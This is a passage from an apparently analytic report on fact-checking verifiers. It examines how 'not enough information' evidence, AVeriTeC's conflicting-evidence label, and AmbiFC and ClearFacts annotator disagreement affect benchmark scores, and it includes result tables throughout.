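|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unrelated passages | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near misses | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited but not decisive | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |
| No training, always answers NEI | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 |

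A verifier trained on placeholders is perfect on placeholders but never recognizes a near miss. Two similar models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, produced the same scores of 1.000 and 0.000 in all five runs. Training on unrelated passages works better, but the resulting verifier still does worse on near misses than one that always answers NEI.

The verifier trained on placeholders may have learned to detect short evidence rather than the placeholder itself. It scored 0.947 on the position-biased test set, where the evidence for "not enough information" claims is real text but only about a twelfth as long as the evidence for supported and refuted claims.

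The verifiers in the lower rows also scored poorly. The one trained on text that was cited but not decisive did slightly worse on near misses than a constant answer would. On the kind of evidence it was trained on, its average F1 for "supported" and "refuted" was about 0.29, while always answering "supported" would give 0.30. These verifiers are useful for studying what models learn from training, but none would be much use as a fact-checker.

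### Near misses that weren't

A text that looks insufficient may still settle the claim. Two annotators checked 250 items labeled "not enough information" (NEI), all of them either near misses or cited but not decisive. They judged 27 (10.8%) to be mislabeled, because the evidence supported the claim in 14 cases and refuted it in 13. If the 61 NEI items in a test set contain errors at the same rate, a verifier that makes no mistakes would have an NEI-F1 of only about 0.94.

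Of the 223 valid items, 195 had evidence related closely enough to the claim to count as hard. Only 54 of these belonged to claims that Qiu and colleagues had kept out of training. The next table shows how DeBERTa labeled those 54 after each kind of training. Since every item is NEI, the first column is also the recall.

| Trained on | NEI | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | 0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
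| Position-biased | 0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Cited but not decisive | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Near misses | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |

Fifty-four items are enough to establish the main difference, since the 95% confidence interval for recall is 0% to 6.6% after training on placeholders and 59% to 79% after training on near misses. But the sample is too small to tell whether near misses are better training material than text that is cited but not decisive.

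Qiu and colleagues call the errors after placeholder training "high-confidence misclassification". The verifier did give NEI a very low probability, 0.013 on average, but it gave "supported" an average of 0.540 and "refuted" 0.448. Those two probabilities must have been close on many items, even though the verifier nearly always answered "supported". A system that withheld verdicts with a probability below 0.7 would have caught a good part of these errors.

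### A language model before and after fine-tuning

Most people who use a language model as a verifier prompt it without training it. Qiu and colleagues tested this approach with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2024, then fine-tuned copies of it on 831 examples, again changing only the NEI evidence. In the table, "hard evidence" means near misses and text that is cited but not decisive.

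| Qwen2.5-7B | NEI-F1, placeholders | NEI-F1, hard evidence | Recall on the 54 items | F1 for "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96.3% | 0.532 |
| Fine-tuned on placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1.1% | 0.645 |
| Fine-tuned on hard evidence | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90.0% | 0.784 |
| Fine-tuned on all five kinds | 0.955 | 0.817 | 85.6% | 0.795 |

Fine-tuning on placeholders destroyed an ability the model already had. A researcher who tested only on placeholders would have seen the score rise to 1.000 and concluded that the training had worked.

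The high recall before fine-tuning is partly an artifact of Qwen answering NEI too often. It gave that answer for 45.3% of the claims in the main tests, although NEI was the right answer for only 34.5%, and it missed many refuted claims. After fine-tuning on all five kinds of evidence, it answered NEI 34.3% of the time. Its recall on the 54 items fell by about 11 points, but it became better at verifying claims.

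DeBERTa had higher recall on these items when trained on all five kinds than when trained on hard evidence alone (91.5% against 77.0%). Qwen had lower recall when trained on all five. The researchers kept the number of training examples equal only for Qwen, so DeBERTa's gain from the full mixture may come partly from extra data.

Qiu and colleagues also tested FEVER and HoVer. On FEVER, they used only very simple models based on word frequencies or on length and overlap. On HoVer, whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia pages, they removed one necessary fact, much as Atanasova and colleagues had done. Models trained on placeholders again scored perfectly on placeholders but 0.000 on near misses in FEVER and on incomplete evidence in HoVer. For the claim that Brett Herron's team competes in two rugby tournaments, the verifier gave "supported" a probability of 0.981 although a needed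 fact was missing. Nobody checked the HoVer items by hand, so the remaining evidence may sometimes have been sufficient.

These experiments don't show how current large models behave. The researchers fine-tuned only one language model, Qwen, because a second, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its answers too much when they reordered the labels in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's scores on easy and hard evidence differed by only about 0.05, and larger models may do even better. The findings matter more for small models trained specifically for verification, such as MiniCheck, although the documents with a missing sentence in MiniCheck's training data are closer to hard evidence than to placeholders.

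### When should a verifier abstain?

In NEI-CAP, people decided whether the evidence for the hardest items was insufficient. Larger studies often lack such judgments. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 6,137 PolitiFact claims and let them choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or NEI. In the main experiment, each prompt contained three to nine summaries of PolitiFact articles, selected by a search.

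PolitiFact's ratings don't show when a model should have abstained, so DeVerna and colleagues left "not enough information" (NEI) out of their main score. In an appendix, they treated the evidence as sufficient if the search had found the article about that particular claim, and counted NEI as correct only if it hadn't. By this standard, the models had high accuracy but low precision and recall, and the researchers concluded that the models signal uncertainty poorly.

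The low precision is partly a consequence of the definition. The search found the right article for 97% of the claims, so a model that never abstained would be 97% accurate. The models answered NEI for roughly 10% of claims. Even if these had included every claim without its article, at most three in ten abstentions would have counted as correct. (The paper also swaps the terms "false positive" and "false negative", so its precision and recall may be the wrong way round, but both are low.)

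Finding the article is also a doubtful test of whether the evidence is sufficient. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so "sufficient" meant that the prompt contained the answer. When the article was missing, a model might still know the answer from training, or find it in a summary about another politician who had made the same claim. Under the definition, a correct rating then counts as a failure to abstain.

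Abstaining may also be reasonable when the right article is in the prompt. With six summaries, DeepSeek-V3 gave the correct rating for 85% of claims, and its precision averaged 97% across the ratings. This suggests that it abstained on about 12% of claims and gave a wrong rating on about 3%. The search had found the right article for 98% of claims, so the verdict was in the prompt for most of those abstentions. But the summaries didn't necessarily quote the claim, so the model had to identify which of the six was about it, and NEI was the appropriate answer if it couldn't.

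There is some evidence that failed searches led the models to use NEI more often. They used it almost twice as often for claims rated "pants on fire", for which the search also missed the right article more often. DeVerna and colleagues could test this by withholding the article for a random half of the claims and having people judge whether the remaining summaries settle each claim. This would provide far more cases where abstaining is correct, although a model could still answer from memory.

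### What an NEI score can tell us

High recall on NEI items proves little by itself, because a verifier that always answers NEI has a recall of 100%. One trained verifier came close to this. Qiu and colleagues paired each of 114 claims with decisive evidence and then with evidence that people had judged insufficient. SciBERT, trained on position-biased evidence, correctly answered NEI for all 114 insufficient texts. But it also answered NEI for nearly all the decisive ones, and gave the correct label for only 0.6% of them.

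The 114 pairs allow a stricter test, in which the verifier gets credit only if it labels both versions of a claim correctly. Always giving the same answer scores zero. Qwen got both versions right in 53.5% of the pairs before fine-tuning, 12.6% after fine-tuning on placeholders and about 65% after fine-tuning on either mixture. This seems to be the paper's most informative measure, since the verifier has to change its answer when the evidence changes. A verifier could still pass without reading carefully, because the two texts can also differ in length or style. DeBERTa trained on placeholders recognized 89.8% of the insufficient texts in the pairs, though it missed all 54 of the other hard items. The texts in the pairs averaged only 24 tokens, so DeBERTa could again have been reacting to their length.

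A high NEI-F1 is harder to reach this way, and it shows that a verifier can separate a benchmark's NEI items from the rest. Whether the verifier does so by judging the evidence depends on how the researchers built the NEI items. If 80% of them were placeholders, a verifier could reach 80% recall without recognizing any near misses. The same doubt applies to the NEI claims in JSFactCheckBench.

Qiu and colleagues recommend publishing a separate score for each kind of NEI evidence, along with how often the verifier wrongly answers "supported" or "refuted". Benchmark designers would have to record where the NEI evidence came from, which is easy to do while building the dataset but may be impossible later. The scores would still cover only the first of the two senses of NEI, where the text doesn't settle the claim. None of these experiments tests whether a verifier can recognize that a question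 is unsettled among the people who study it.

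## AVeriTeC: conflicting evidence as a fourth label

FEVER and SciFact have no separate label for claims that remain unresolved because the available sources disagree. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) added one. Its dataset contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated. The labels are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

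### How annotators labeled real claims

One annotator reads a fact-checking article, extracts the claim and adds any context it needs. For example, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" becomes a claim about Nigeria. Opinions and predictions are removed at this stage. A second annotator writes questions about the claim, answers them from web pages published before the claim, and chooses a label. A third sees only the claim and these questions and answers, and chooses a label independently. This annotator can also choose "claim too vague", which the guidelines illustrate with "Ohio is the best state". If the two labels differ, new annotators repeat both steps. If those labels differ too, the claim is discarded.

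About a quarter of the claims needed the second round. Because of this procedure, a claim labeled "not enough evidence" comes with the questions annotators asked and what they found, whereas FEVER's annotators recorded nothing for such claims.

The table shows how common each label is, including in two test sets that the organizers of later competitions added. The last column is the sum of the "supported" and "refuted" shares, which is the highest accuracy a system can reach if it never uses the other two labels.

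| Set | Claims | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting/cherry-picking | Ceiling with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,068 | 27.6% | 56.8% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 84.4% |
| Development | 500 | 24.4% | 61.0% | 7.0% | 7.6% | 85.4% |
| Test, 2023 | 1,000 | 25.5% | 62.0% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 87.5% |
| Test, 2024 | 1,215 | 17.3% | 66.5% | 12.1% | 4.1% | 83.8% |
| Test, 2025 | 1,000 | 22.2% | 71.9% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 94.1% |

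Most AVeriTeC claims are labeled refuted because journalists tend to investigate claims that look false. On the 2025 test set, a system that never predicts two of the four labels could still reach 94.1% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy could not exceed 50%.

To measure agreement, new annotators collected evidence and chose labels for 100 of the claims. AVeriTeC reports a kappa of 0.619, assuming that raters choosing by chance would pick each label equally often. With four labels, that means the old and new labels matched on about 71% of the claims. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for how common "refuted" is, was 0.503. The paper doesn't report agreement for each label separately.

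### Accurate but misleading

Cherry-picking means selecting facts that favor a conclusion and leaving out the rest. The guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election", where the evidence shows that Alice has only run unopposed. The claim is literally true, so "refuted" is wrong, but labeling it "supported" would endorse the impression that voters have repeatedly preferred her to someone else. A verifier with only these two labels would have to answer "supported" if it applied the usual definition, since the evidence establishes everything the claim states.

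Real cases are less clear. In 2020 the American politician Morgan Griffith claimed that the US had succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. The annotators found that emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, and that carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. They labeled the claim "conflicting/cherry-picking". But even if all greenhouse gas emissions had risen by 3.4%, they would still have been about 9% below the 2007 level, so another annotator could reasonably have chosen "supported".

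The label also combines two different problems. When two sources give different passenger numbers for the Velmouth tram, a verifier has to notice the contradiction, and a better source might settle the matter. In Alice's case the sources agree, and more evidence about her elections wouldn't change anything, so the verifier has to notice what the claim leaves out. Eldifrawi and colleagues counted both cases as "unverifiable".

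The conflicting evidence label can also apply after a recent change, for example if Alice supports industrial subsidies now but used to oppose them. Under the guidelines, a claim that she has *always* supported them is "refuted".

### Claims with several parts

Annotators split a claim into separate claims where they can. When the parts are too closely connected to split, the guidelines have annotators label the whole claim refuted if one part is refuted and another is unsettled, and "not enough evidence" if one part is supported and another is unsettled. DeepFact uses the same worst-part rule.

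Take the invented claim "When the Velmouth tram opened in 1998, it was the first in the country to run without drivers".

| Opened in 1998 | First without drivers | AVeriTeC label | Two-label scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Unsettled | Not enough evidence | Not supported |
| Contradicted | Unsettled | Refuted | Not supported |
| Confirmed | Contradicted | Probably refuted | Not supported |

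The guidelines don't list the last combination, in which one part of a claim is supported and another is refuted. "Refuted" seems right because the guidelines give that label to claims about a period of time that are wrong for only part of it. However, AVeriTeC's baseline system labels a claim "conflicting" whenever some evidence supports it and some refutes it, so it would treat this partly wrong claim as a dispute between sources.

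For causal claims such as "the tram makes a profit because it has no drivers", annotators judge only the causal link, so they can label the claim refuted even if the tram is profitable and driverless.

In AVeriTeC, the choice between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" depends on how much doubt an annotator feels. The guidelines allow "refuted" for "Shakira is Canadian", because so much is known about her that a connection to Canada would have turned up. FEVER's guidelines give the same claim as an example of "not enough info". AVeriTeC's annotators should choose "not enough evidence" for the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence, because records of an earlier curfew might not be online.

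### The shared tasks

In 2024, 21 teams competed to build a fact-checker for AVeriTeC. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for each gold label. The main metric, the AVeriTeC score, is the share of claims for which a system gives the right label and evidence similar enough to the annotators'.

| Team (rank) | All claims | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting/cherry-picking |
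|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA_MAI (1) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| HUMANE (2) | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Dunamu-ml (4) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Papelo (5) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SynApSe (7) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Average of all entries | n/a | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Papelo scored zero on the two rare labels because the team prevented its model from using them after the model chose them too often. Other teams also ignored these labels. This lowered scores only slightly, since the two labels covered about 14.5% of the test claims and the winning system got only about 2 of its 63 points from them.

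The organizers also had participants read the evidence that other teams' systems had retrieved and choose a label themselves. Going by the published percentages, they chose "not enough evidence" for 68 of 278 items. The systems had labeled 41 of those "refuted" and only 15 "not enough evidence".

A team that wants a high score has reason to guess "refuted" when its system's search fails. Annotators chose the gold label based on what they found with a fact-checking article in front of them, so a failed search doesn't make "not enough evidence" the correct label. A system that gave that label whenever its search failed would usually be wrong.

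The second task, in 2025, was harder in some ways because teams could use only models with openly available weights, and had one GPU and an average of one minute per claim. The winner scored 0.33. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system scored above 0.1 on the "not enough evidence" and "conflicting" classes. It cites the task's report, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), but doesn't name the metric. The task's report uses three metrics. Two of them rate only the questions and the evidence, so the 0.1 figure is most likely the third, the AVeriTeC score, which the first task's report also broke down by label.

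If so, 0.1 represents very few claims. The 2025 test set has 17 conflicting claims and 42 with not enough evidence, so each system got at most one conflicting claim and four not-enough-evidence claims right. A system that correctly labels a fifth of all conflicting claims would still have about a 12% chance of getting no more than one of 17 right.

The score also doesn't show whether a system chose the wrong label or found the wrong evidence. In 2024, the organizers measured evidence by its word overlap with the annotators' questions and answers and required a score of at least 0.25. Evidence from two groups of annotators who had worked on the same claims for the original dataset averaged only 0.22 when compared this way, often because they had used different sources to reach the same verdict. For the second task, Akhtar and colleagues switched to a language model that checks how many of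 the facts in the annotators' evidence a system has found. This changed the ranking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, reprints the scores under both methods. The team EFC came fifth under the new method with 0.20 but would have beaten the winner by 0.49 to 0.41 under the old one.

### When the judge abstains and when a rule overrides it

A system can also answer "not enough evidence" for different reasons. The language model that reads the evidence, which Pavlíček and colleagues call the judge, may label the evidence insufficient, or it may return a verdict that the program then rejects.

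They separated the two by saving the judge's answers before and after these checks. They tested 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from its harder successor FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. In the first experiment, the system searched small collections of the annotators' own evidence, so it almost always found what it needed. The judge, a nine-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, read up to eight passages, chose a label and recorded whether each passage supported or refuted the claim.

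Four rules then checked the answer:

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needed at least one passage that the judge had confidently marked the same way.
- "Supported" also required the judge to report that the evidence covered the whole claim.
- "Conflicting" required passages on both sides, and passages on both sides required "conflicting".
- If the claim contained a word like "said" or "declared", a second model call checked whether the evidence established who had said what and when.

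Any verdict that failed a rule became "not enough information".

The system gave that label to 34 claims whose gold label was "supported" or "refuted". For 33 of them, the judge received all the evidence the annotators considered necessary. The next table shows where those 33 labels came from.

| Source of the label | FEVER and FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge abstained | 7 | 8 | 15 |
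| A rule replaced the judge's verdict | 4 | 14 | 18 |

The judge's original verdict was correct in 10 of the 18 overridden cases. The rule about reported statements caused seven of those overrides, and it was sometimes applied by mistake. For example, a claim that 35% of Nigeria's revenue "goes to states" triggered the rule because "states" was misread as a verb. In five other cases, the judge's reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but its verdict was "supported". The rules detected the contradiction but could only replace the verdict with an abstention.

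When the judge abstained on AVeriTeC claims, it often seemed to require stronger proof than the annotators did. In four cases, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators counted this as refutation, but the judge abstained on the grounds that the passages didn't address the event itself.

Across all 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules reduced accuracy from 71% to 65%, slightly below the 66% for always answering "refuted". The system used the "not enough information" label far too often, giving it to 30 claims when only seven had it as their gold label, though it found six of those seven. The shared-task systems mostly used it too rarely.

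The rule about conflicting evidence did no harm in this test, since all five verdicts it replaced were wrong, but it doesn't fit cherry-picking well. For example, evidence that Alice ran unopposed doesn't refute the claim that she never lost an election, so a judge that correctly chose AVeriTeC's fourth label might have no passage to list as refuting. The test could easily have missed this problem because the sample had only six conflicting claims.

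The number of abstentions caused by the rules depends on the judge and on which rules are used. When ten models judged the same evidence, they answered "not enough information" 476 times for claims with a decisive gold label, and the rules caused only 85 of those answers. This experiment didn't include the rule about reported statements, and nobody checked whether the evidence was complete.

The main results are also exploratory. The researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system, and when they reran it on the same evidence, the judge's verdict changed on 20 claims.

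### Weak systems, unclear labels or too few examples

The original baseline's results help separate the effects of search and judgment. When it used the annotators' evidence instead of evidence it had found itself, its F1 score rose from 0.16 to 0.59 for "not enough evidence" and from 0.10 to 0.15 for "conflicting". Better search therefore helped greatly with "not enough evidence" but hardly at all with "conflicting".

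The baseline used BERT, which is small and now very old, but search is still difficult for newer systems. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the annotators' answers with archived web pages, accuracy on AVeriTeC fell from 65% to 36%. Only 39 of the 99 claims with cited pages had all of those pages in the archive. Low scores on "not enough evidence" therefore only partly reflect poor judgment.

"Conflicting" seems difficult even for stronger models with good search. Herbert Ullrich, Tomáš Mlynář and Jan Drchal, whose system came third in 2024, report in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) that their prototypes had an F1 close to zero on this label. They then trained a separate classifier to detect it, which also failed. They blame the shortage of examples in the training set, which has only about 200. That explains the classifier's failure better than the prototypes', because the final version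 of their system relied on OpenAI's GPT-4o rather than a model trained for the task.

The label's definition is probably also part of the problem. A model that checks for contradictions will miss cherry-picking, and one that checks for missing context will find some in almost any short claim. Annotators face the same difficulty. They agreed on about 71% of claims overall, but agreement on the rare labels could be much lower without changing that figure much. Discarding claims after repeated disagreement may hide part of the problem by removing the most debatable ones.

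Refuted claims are 42 times as common as conflicting ones in the 2025 test set, so even a good system would gain little by predicting "conflicting". That label is a better guess than "refuted" only when the evidence has a feature that is more than 42 times as likely to appear with a conflicting claim as with a refuted one.

A modest amount of extra annotation could show how much each of these causes matters, which the published scores can't. The three test sets together contain about 130 claims labeled as conflicting. New annotators could relabel these from the existing evidence, mixed in with other claims, and mark disagreement between sources separately from cherry-picking. If the annotators agreed with one another and systems given the same evidence still failed, the problem would be in the systems.

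## AmbiFC and ClearFacts: keeping or removing claims on which annotators disagree

AVeriTeC discards the most disputed claims, which probably makes its remaining labels more reliable, but those labels can't show what a verifier does when people disagree. AmbiFC keeps disputed claims and records every annotator's answer, while ClearFacts removes them because they can distort comparisons between verifiers.

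### How AmbiFC records disagreement

AmbiFC's claims come from yes/no questions that people typed into a search engine. Crowd workers turned each question into a statement, so "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild". *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) paired 10,722 such claims with Wikipedia passages of up to 20 sentences, making 51,369 pairs. Two annotators decided whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. If either chose "supporting" or "refuting", three more annotators labeled the pair.

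Glockner and colleagues keep the share of annotators who chose each label, called a soft label, instead of picking one gold label. For example, the claim "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" is paired with a passage saying that people in Britain can legally keep skunks without a license. Five of seven annotators labeled the claim refuted, one supported and one neutral, so the soft label is 71% refuted, 14% supported and 14% neutral.

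Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) had earlier treated disagreement in the same data as a problem to resolve. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, they used an algorithm called MACE to infer a single label from the votes, and dropped the 5% of annotations with the most uncertain results.

AmbiFC's annotators could also flag doubtful cases. Those who chose "supporting" or "refuting" could add "uncertain", and those who chose "neutral" could add "relevant". A single flag puts a pair in the uncertain subset, which contains 26,680 pairs, or 52% of the dataset. This criterion is broad, because a passage can be relevant to a claim and still clearly fail to settle it. Pairs with five annotators also have more chances to be flagged than pairs with two.

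The flags predict disagreement, so annotators seem to know, to some extent, which claims other people will read differently. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure like kappa that works with any number of annotators, is 0.815 for the certain subset and 0.206 for the uncertain one. The first figure is high partly because annotators unanimously labeled about three quarters of the certain pairs neutral. Among certain pairs with at least five annotators, alpha is 0.553. *VeriTrail* (2025), which asked annotators about their uncertainty in a similar way, reports that alpha dropped to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator felt unsure.

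### Why the annotators disagreed

The claim about skunks is underspecified because it doesn't name a country. Often a claim seems clear until somebody compares it with the evidence. One AmbiFC claim is that recording a conversation is illegal in Illinois, and the passage distinguishes secret recording from open recording. Some annotators considered the claim refuted because open recording is legal, and others chose "neutral" because the claim doesn't specify the kind of recording.

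To test how much of the disagreement comes from language, Glockner and colleagues examined 384 pairs and noted whether the verdict depended on something the text left unstated. Vague words and underspecified claims were most strongly associated with disagreement. In the claim that Gibraltar coins "can" be used in the UK, for example, "can" might mean that shops sometimes accept them or that they are legal tender. Of seven annotators, four chose "neutral", two "refuted" and one "supported". Inferences about what is likely had the third-strongest association, such as concluding that six wisdom teeth are rare because most adults have four.

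These features and a few control variables, such as negation in the claim, explain about 37% of the variation in agreement, which is substantial for such a subjective task. However, one person classified nearly all the pairs. If that person could see the annotators' votes, those votes may have influenced the classification.

The researchers also found that annotators who gave the same verdict tended to mark the same sentences as evidence (alpha of 0.565), while agreement among all annotators of a pair was much lower (0.264). They conclude that annotators with different verdicts relied on different sentences. Part of this difference arises because annotators who chose "neutral" would normally have marked no sentences.

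Some disagreement probably comes from incomplete reading rather than ambiguity. In *DIS2DIS*, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) had new annotators rewrite AmbiFC claims until the evidence supported them. One claim was "Gold is the highest an album can go", and its passage listed the Platinum, Multi-Platinum and Diamond awards in that order. In 15% of the rewrites, Platinum was the highest award, and in another 6% it was Multi-Platinum. These annotators had apparently stopped reading once they had enough evidence to reject the claim. They would still have labeled the original claim correctly, but the same habit would produce a wrong label whenever the last sentence of a passage changes the verdict, and a soft label would include that mistake as a valid reading.

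Divided votes are also an imperfect sign of ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos mostly selected claims with the most divided votes in AmbiFC, yet only 403 of the 1,501 items in their dataset have the label "ambiguous". Another 562 are "unsubstantiated", which usually means that the evidence doesn't answer the question, and the other 536 are supported or refuted. (Some items are rewrites from an earlier round, which may have removed an ambiguity.)

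### Scoring a soft prediction

A verifier trained on soft labels returns a probability for each label. Glockner and colleagues' strictest measure compares these probabilities p with the annotators' shares h:

score = 1 − ½(|p_S − h_S| + |p_R − h_R| + |p_N − h_N|),

where S, R and N stand for supported, refuted and neutral. For the claim about skunks, a verifier that is certain of "refuted" scores 0.71. One that answers 10% supported, 70% refuted and 20% neutral scores 0.94. In general, a verifier that puts everything on one label scores the share of annotators who chose that label.

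The researchers use three other measures. The entropy error compares how evenly the verifier and the annotators spread their answers over the labels. It ignores which label gets which share, so a verifier that answers 80% refuted and 20% neutral has no error on a claim that 80% of annotators called supported and 20% called neutral. The ranking score checks only whether the verifier and the annotators rank the labels in the same order. The last is an F1 score, for which the verifier must name every label chosen by at least 20% of the annotators. One careless vote makes a label required when there are five annotators but not when there are seven.

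The table shows results for DeBERTa models that read the whole passage. These models are small and now old. The first row is a baseline that predicts the same average distribution every time.

| Model | Entropy error (lower is better) | Ranking score | Distribution score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distribution | 0.568 | 0.529 | 0.597 | 0.747 |
| Trained on single labels | 0.302 | 0.755 | 0.765 | 0.782 |
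| Same, with confidence rescaled | 0.264 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.801 |
| Trained to name every plausible label | 0.249 | 0.764 | 0.795 | 0.884 |
| Trained on soft labels | 0.228 | 0.773 | 0.826 | 0.867 |

The model trained on soft labels scores best on every measure except F1, where the model trained to predict every plausible label leads. F1 also gives a high score to the baseline, which does not receive the claim as input, so F1 is a poor measure of whether a verifier interprets the evidence correctly.

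Five votes are a small sample, which limits how high even a perfect verifier could score. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a claim supported and 40% neutral, a verifier that predicted these exact shares would have an average distribution score of only 0.83 against the votes of five randomly chosen annotators. Some of the gap between 0.826 and a perfect score may therefore come from noise in the gold labels.

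### Training with and without the uncertain pairs

Glockner and colleagues also trained a soft-label model on the certain subset alone and compared it with one trained on the full dataset. These models first select evidence sentences and then predict the shares. The table shows their distribution scores.

| Tested on | Trained on certain pairs | Trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain pairs | 0.928 | 0.905 |
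| Certain pairs with five or more annotators | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| Uncertain pairs | 0.642 | 0.751 |
| All pairs | 0.781 | 0.826 |

Adding uncertain pairs to the training data improved results everywhere except on the certain subset as a whole. The researchers suggest that this exception arises because the certain subset contains many unanimously neutral pairs, while the uncertain subset has none. The improvement was largest on claims with wording that tends to divide annotators, which suggests that the model learned something about ambiguity. But the full dataset is about twice as large as the certain subset, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Training on equal numbers of pairs would show how much comes from the uncertain ones.

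The dataset also shows how much removing uncertain pairs can raise accuracy. A model trained on single labels from the full dataset correctly labeled 94.4% of the certain test pairs and 68.8% of the uncertain ones, or about 81% across both subsets. Removing the uncertain pairs would add about 13 points without changing the model. The 94.4% is less impressive than it looks, since always answering "neutral" would be correct for at least 74% of the certain pairs.

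Accuracy on uncertain pairs is hard to interpret because the single labels match only 66.9% of the annotators' answers, so even a verifier with perfect accuracy would differ from about a third of those answers.

### How ClearFacts filters claims

*Verifying the Verifiers* uses claims from 14 datasets (the 11 in LLM-AggreFact plus SciFact, HoVer and CoverBench). Each claim is paired with a document and labeled "attributable" or "not attributable" to it, which correspond to "supported" and "not supported".

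A language model, Llama 3.1 405B, first read each claim without its document and discarded about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable. In samples of 100 claims from each dataset, it rejected between 6 (REVEAL) and 85 (RAGTruth). The researchers accepted that the model would reject some good claims because they wanted a clean test set.

Judging claims without their documents seems too strict for this purpose. One discarded claim was "Employees have 52 days to accept", but the verifier would have had the document, which may well explain who the employees are and what they have been offered. This kind of filter also can't catch claims that are ambiguous only in combination with the evidence, like the one about recording conversations in Illinois.

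After removing claims that copied their documents almost word for word and balancing the labels, the researchers had 1,749 claims. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B then labeled them. For about 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the gold label. GPT-4o-mini checked the models' reasoning for completeness, logical coherence and faithfulness, and 344 claims passed all three checks.

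Two of the paper's authors inspected each of the 344 cases to decide whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

| Result | Claims | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | 117 | Both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable | Gold label changed |
| Model error | 68 | Both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable | Gold label kept |
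| Ambiguous | 159 | Any other combination | Claim removed |

The 159 ambiguous claims became a separate dataset, GrayFacts, and the other 1,590 became ClearFacts. "Ambiguous" is a broad category here, since it includes any claim on which the two annotators disagreed. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims, though the researchers rechecked many of the disagreements to rule out careless mistakes.

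In almost half of the 68 model errors, the model missed a detail in the claim. For example, GPT-4o accepted a claim that called a racing manager the "youngest son" of his father, although the document didn't mention his birth order. Partially supported claims in WiCE pose the same difficulty.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

The researchers sorted the GrayFacts claims by their main source of ambiguity. The remaining 2.5% fit none of these types.

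| Type | Share | Claim | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Terry Richardson is a famous fashion photographer | Describes a fashion photographer called Richardson but doesn't give his first name |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The betting company Paddy Power apologized for a tweet | Quotes a spokesperson saying it was a joke and no offense was meant |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The Araona language has the Spanish ñ | Lists the phonetic symbol for that sound |
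| Numerical | 10.1% | The average American man weighs around 198 pounds | Gives 197.9 pounds |

The first three examples are debatable because a verifier has to decide, respectively, whether the context identifies Richardson, whether the spokesperson's statement counts as an apology, and whether it may use knowledge from outside the document. A rule about rounding could settle the last type.

But the example about weight doesn't seem ambiguous, because 197.9 is clearly "around 198". GPT-4o labeled the claim "attributable", and the researchers inspected claims only after a model had disagreed with the gold label, so the gold label was presumably "not attributable". That looks like a mistake. If it is, the line between "ambiguous" and "mislabeled" is uncertain.

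### Why the scores rose

The researchers compared nine verifiers before and after these changes, leaving out the four models that had helped select the claims. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. R1-Qwen and R1-Llama are versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 trained to reason using the output of DeepSeek's R1. The table shows macro-F1 for the top five, with ranks in parentheses. The middle column is an estimate made for this report.

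| Verifier | Before | Ambiguous claims removed | ClearFacts (labels also corrected) | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | about 80 | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | about 77 | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
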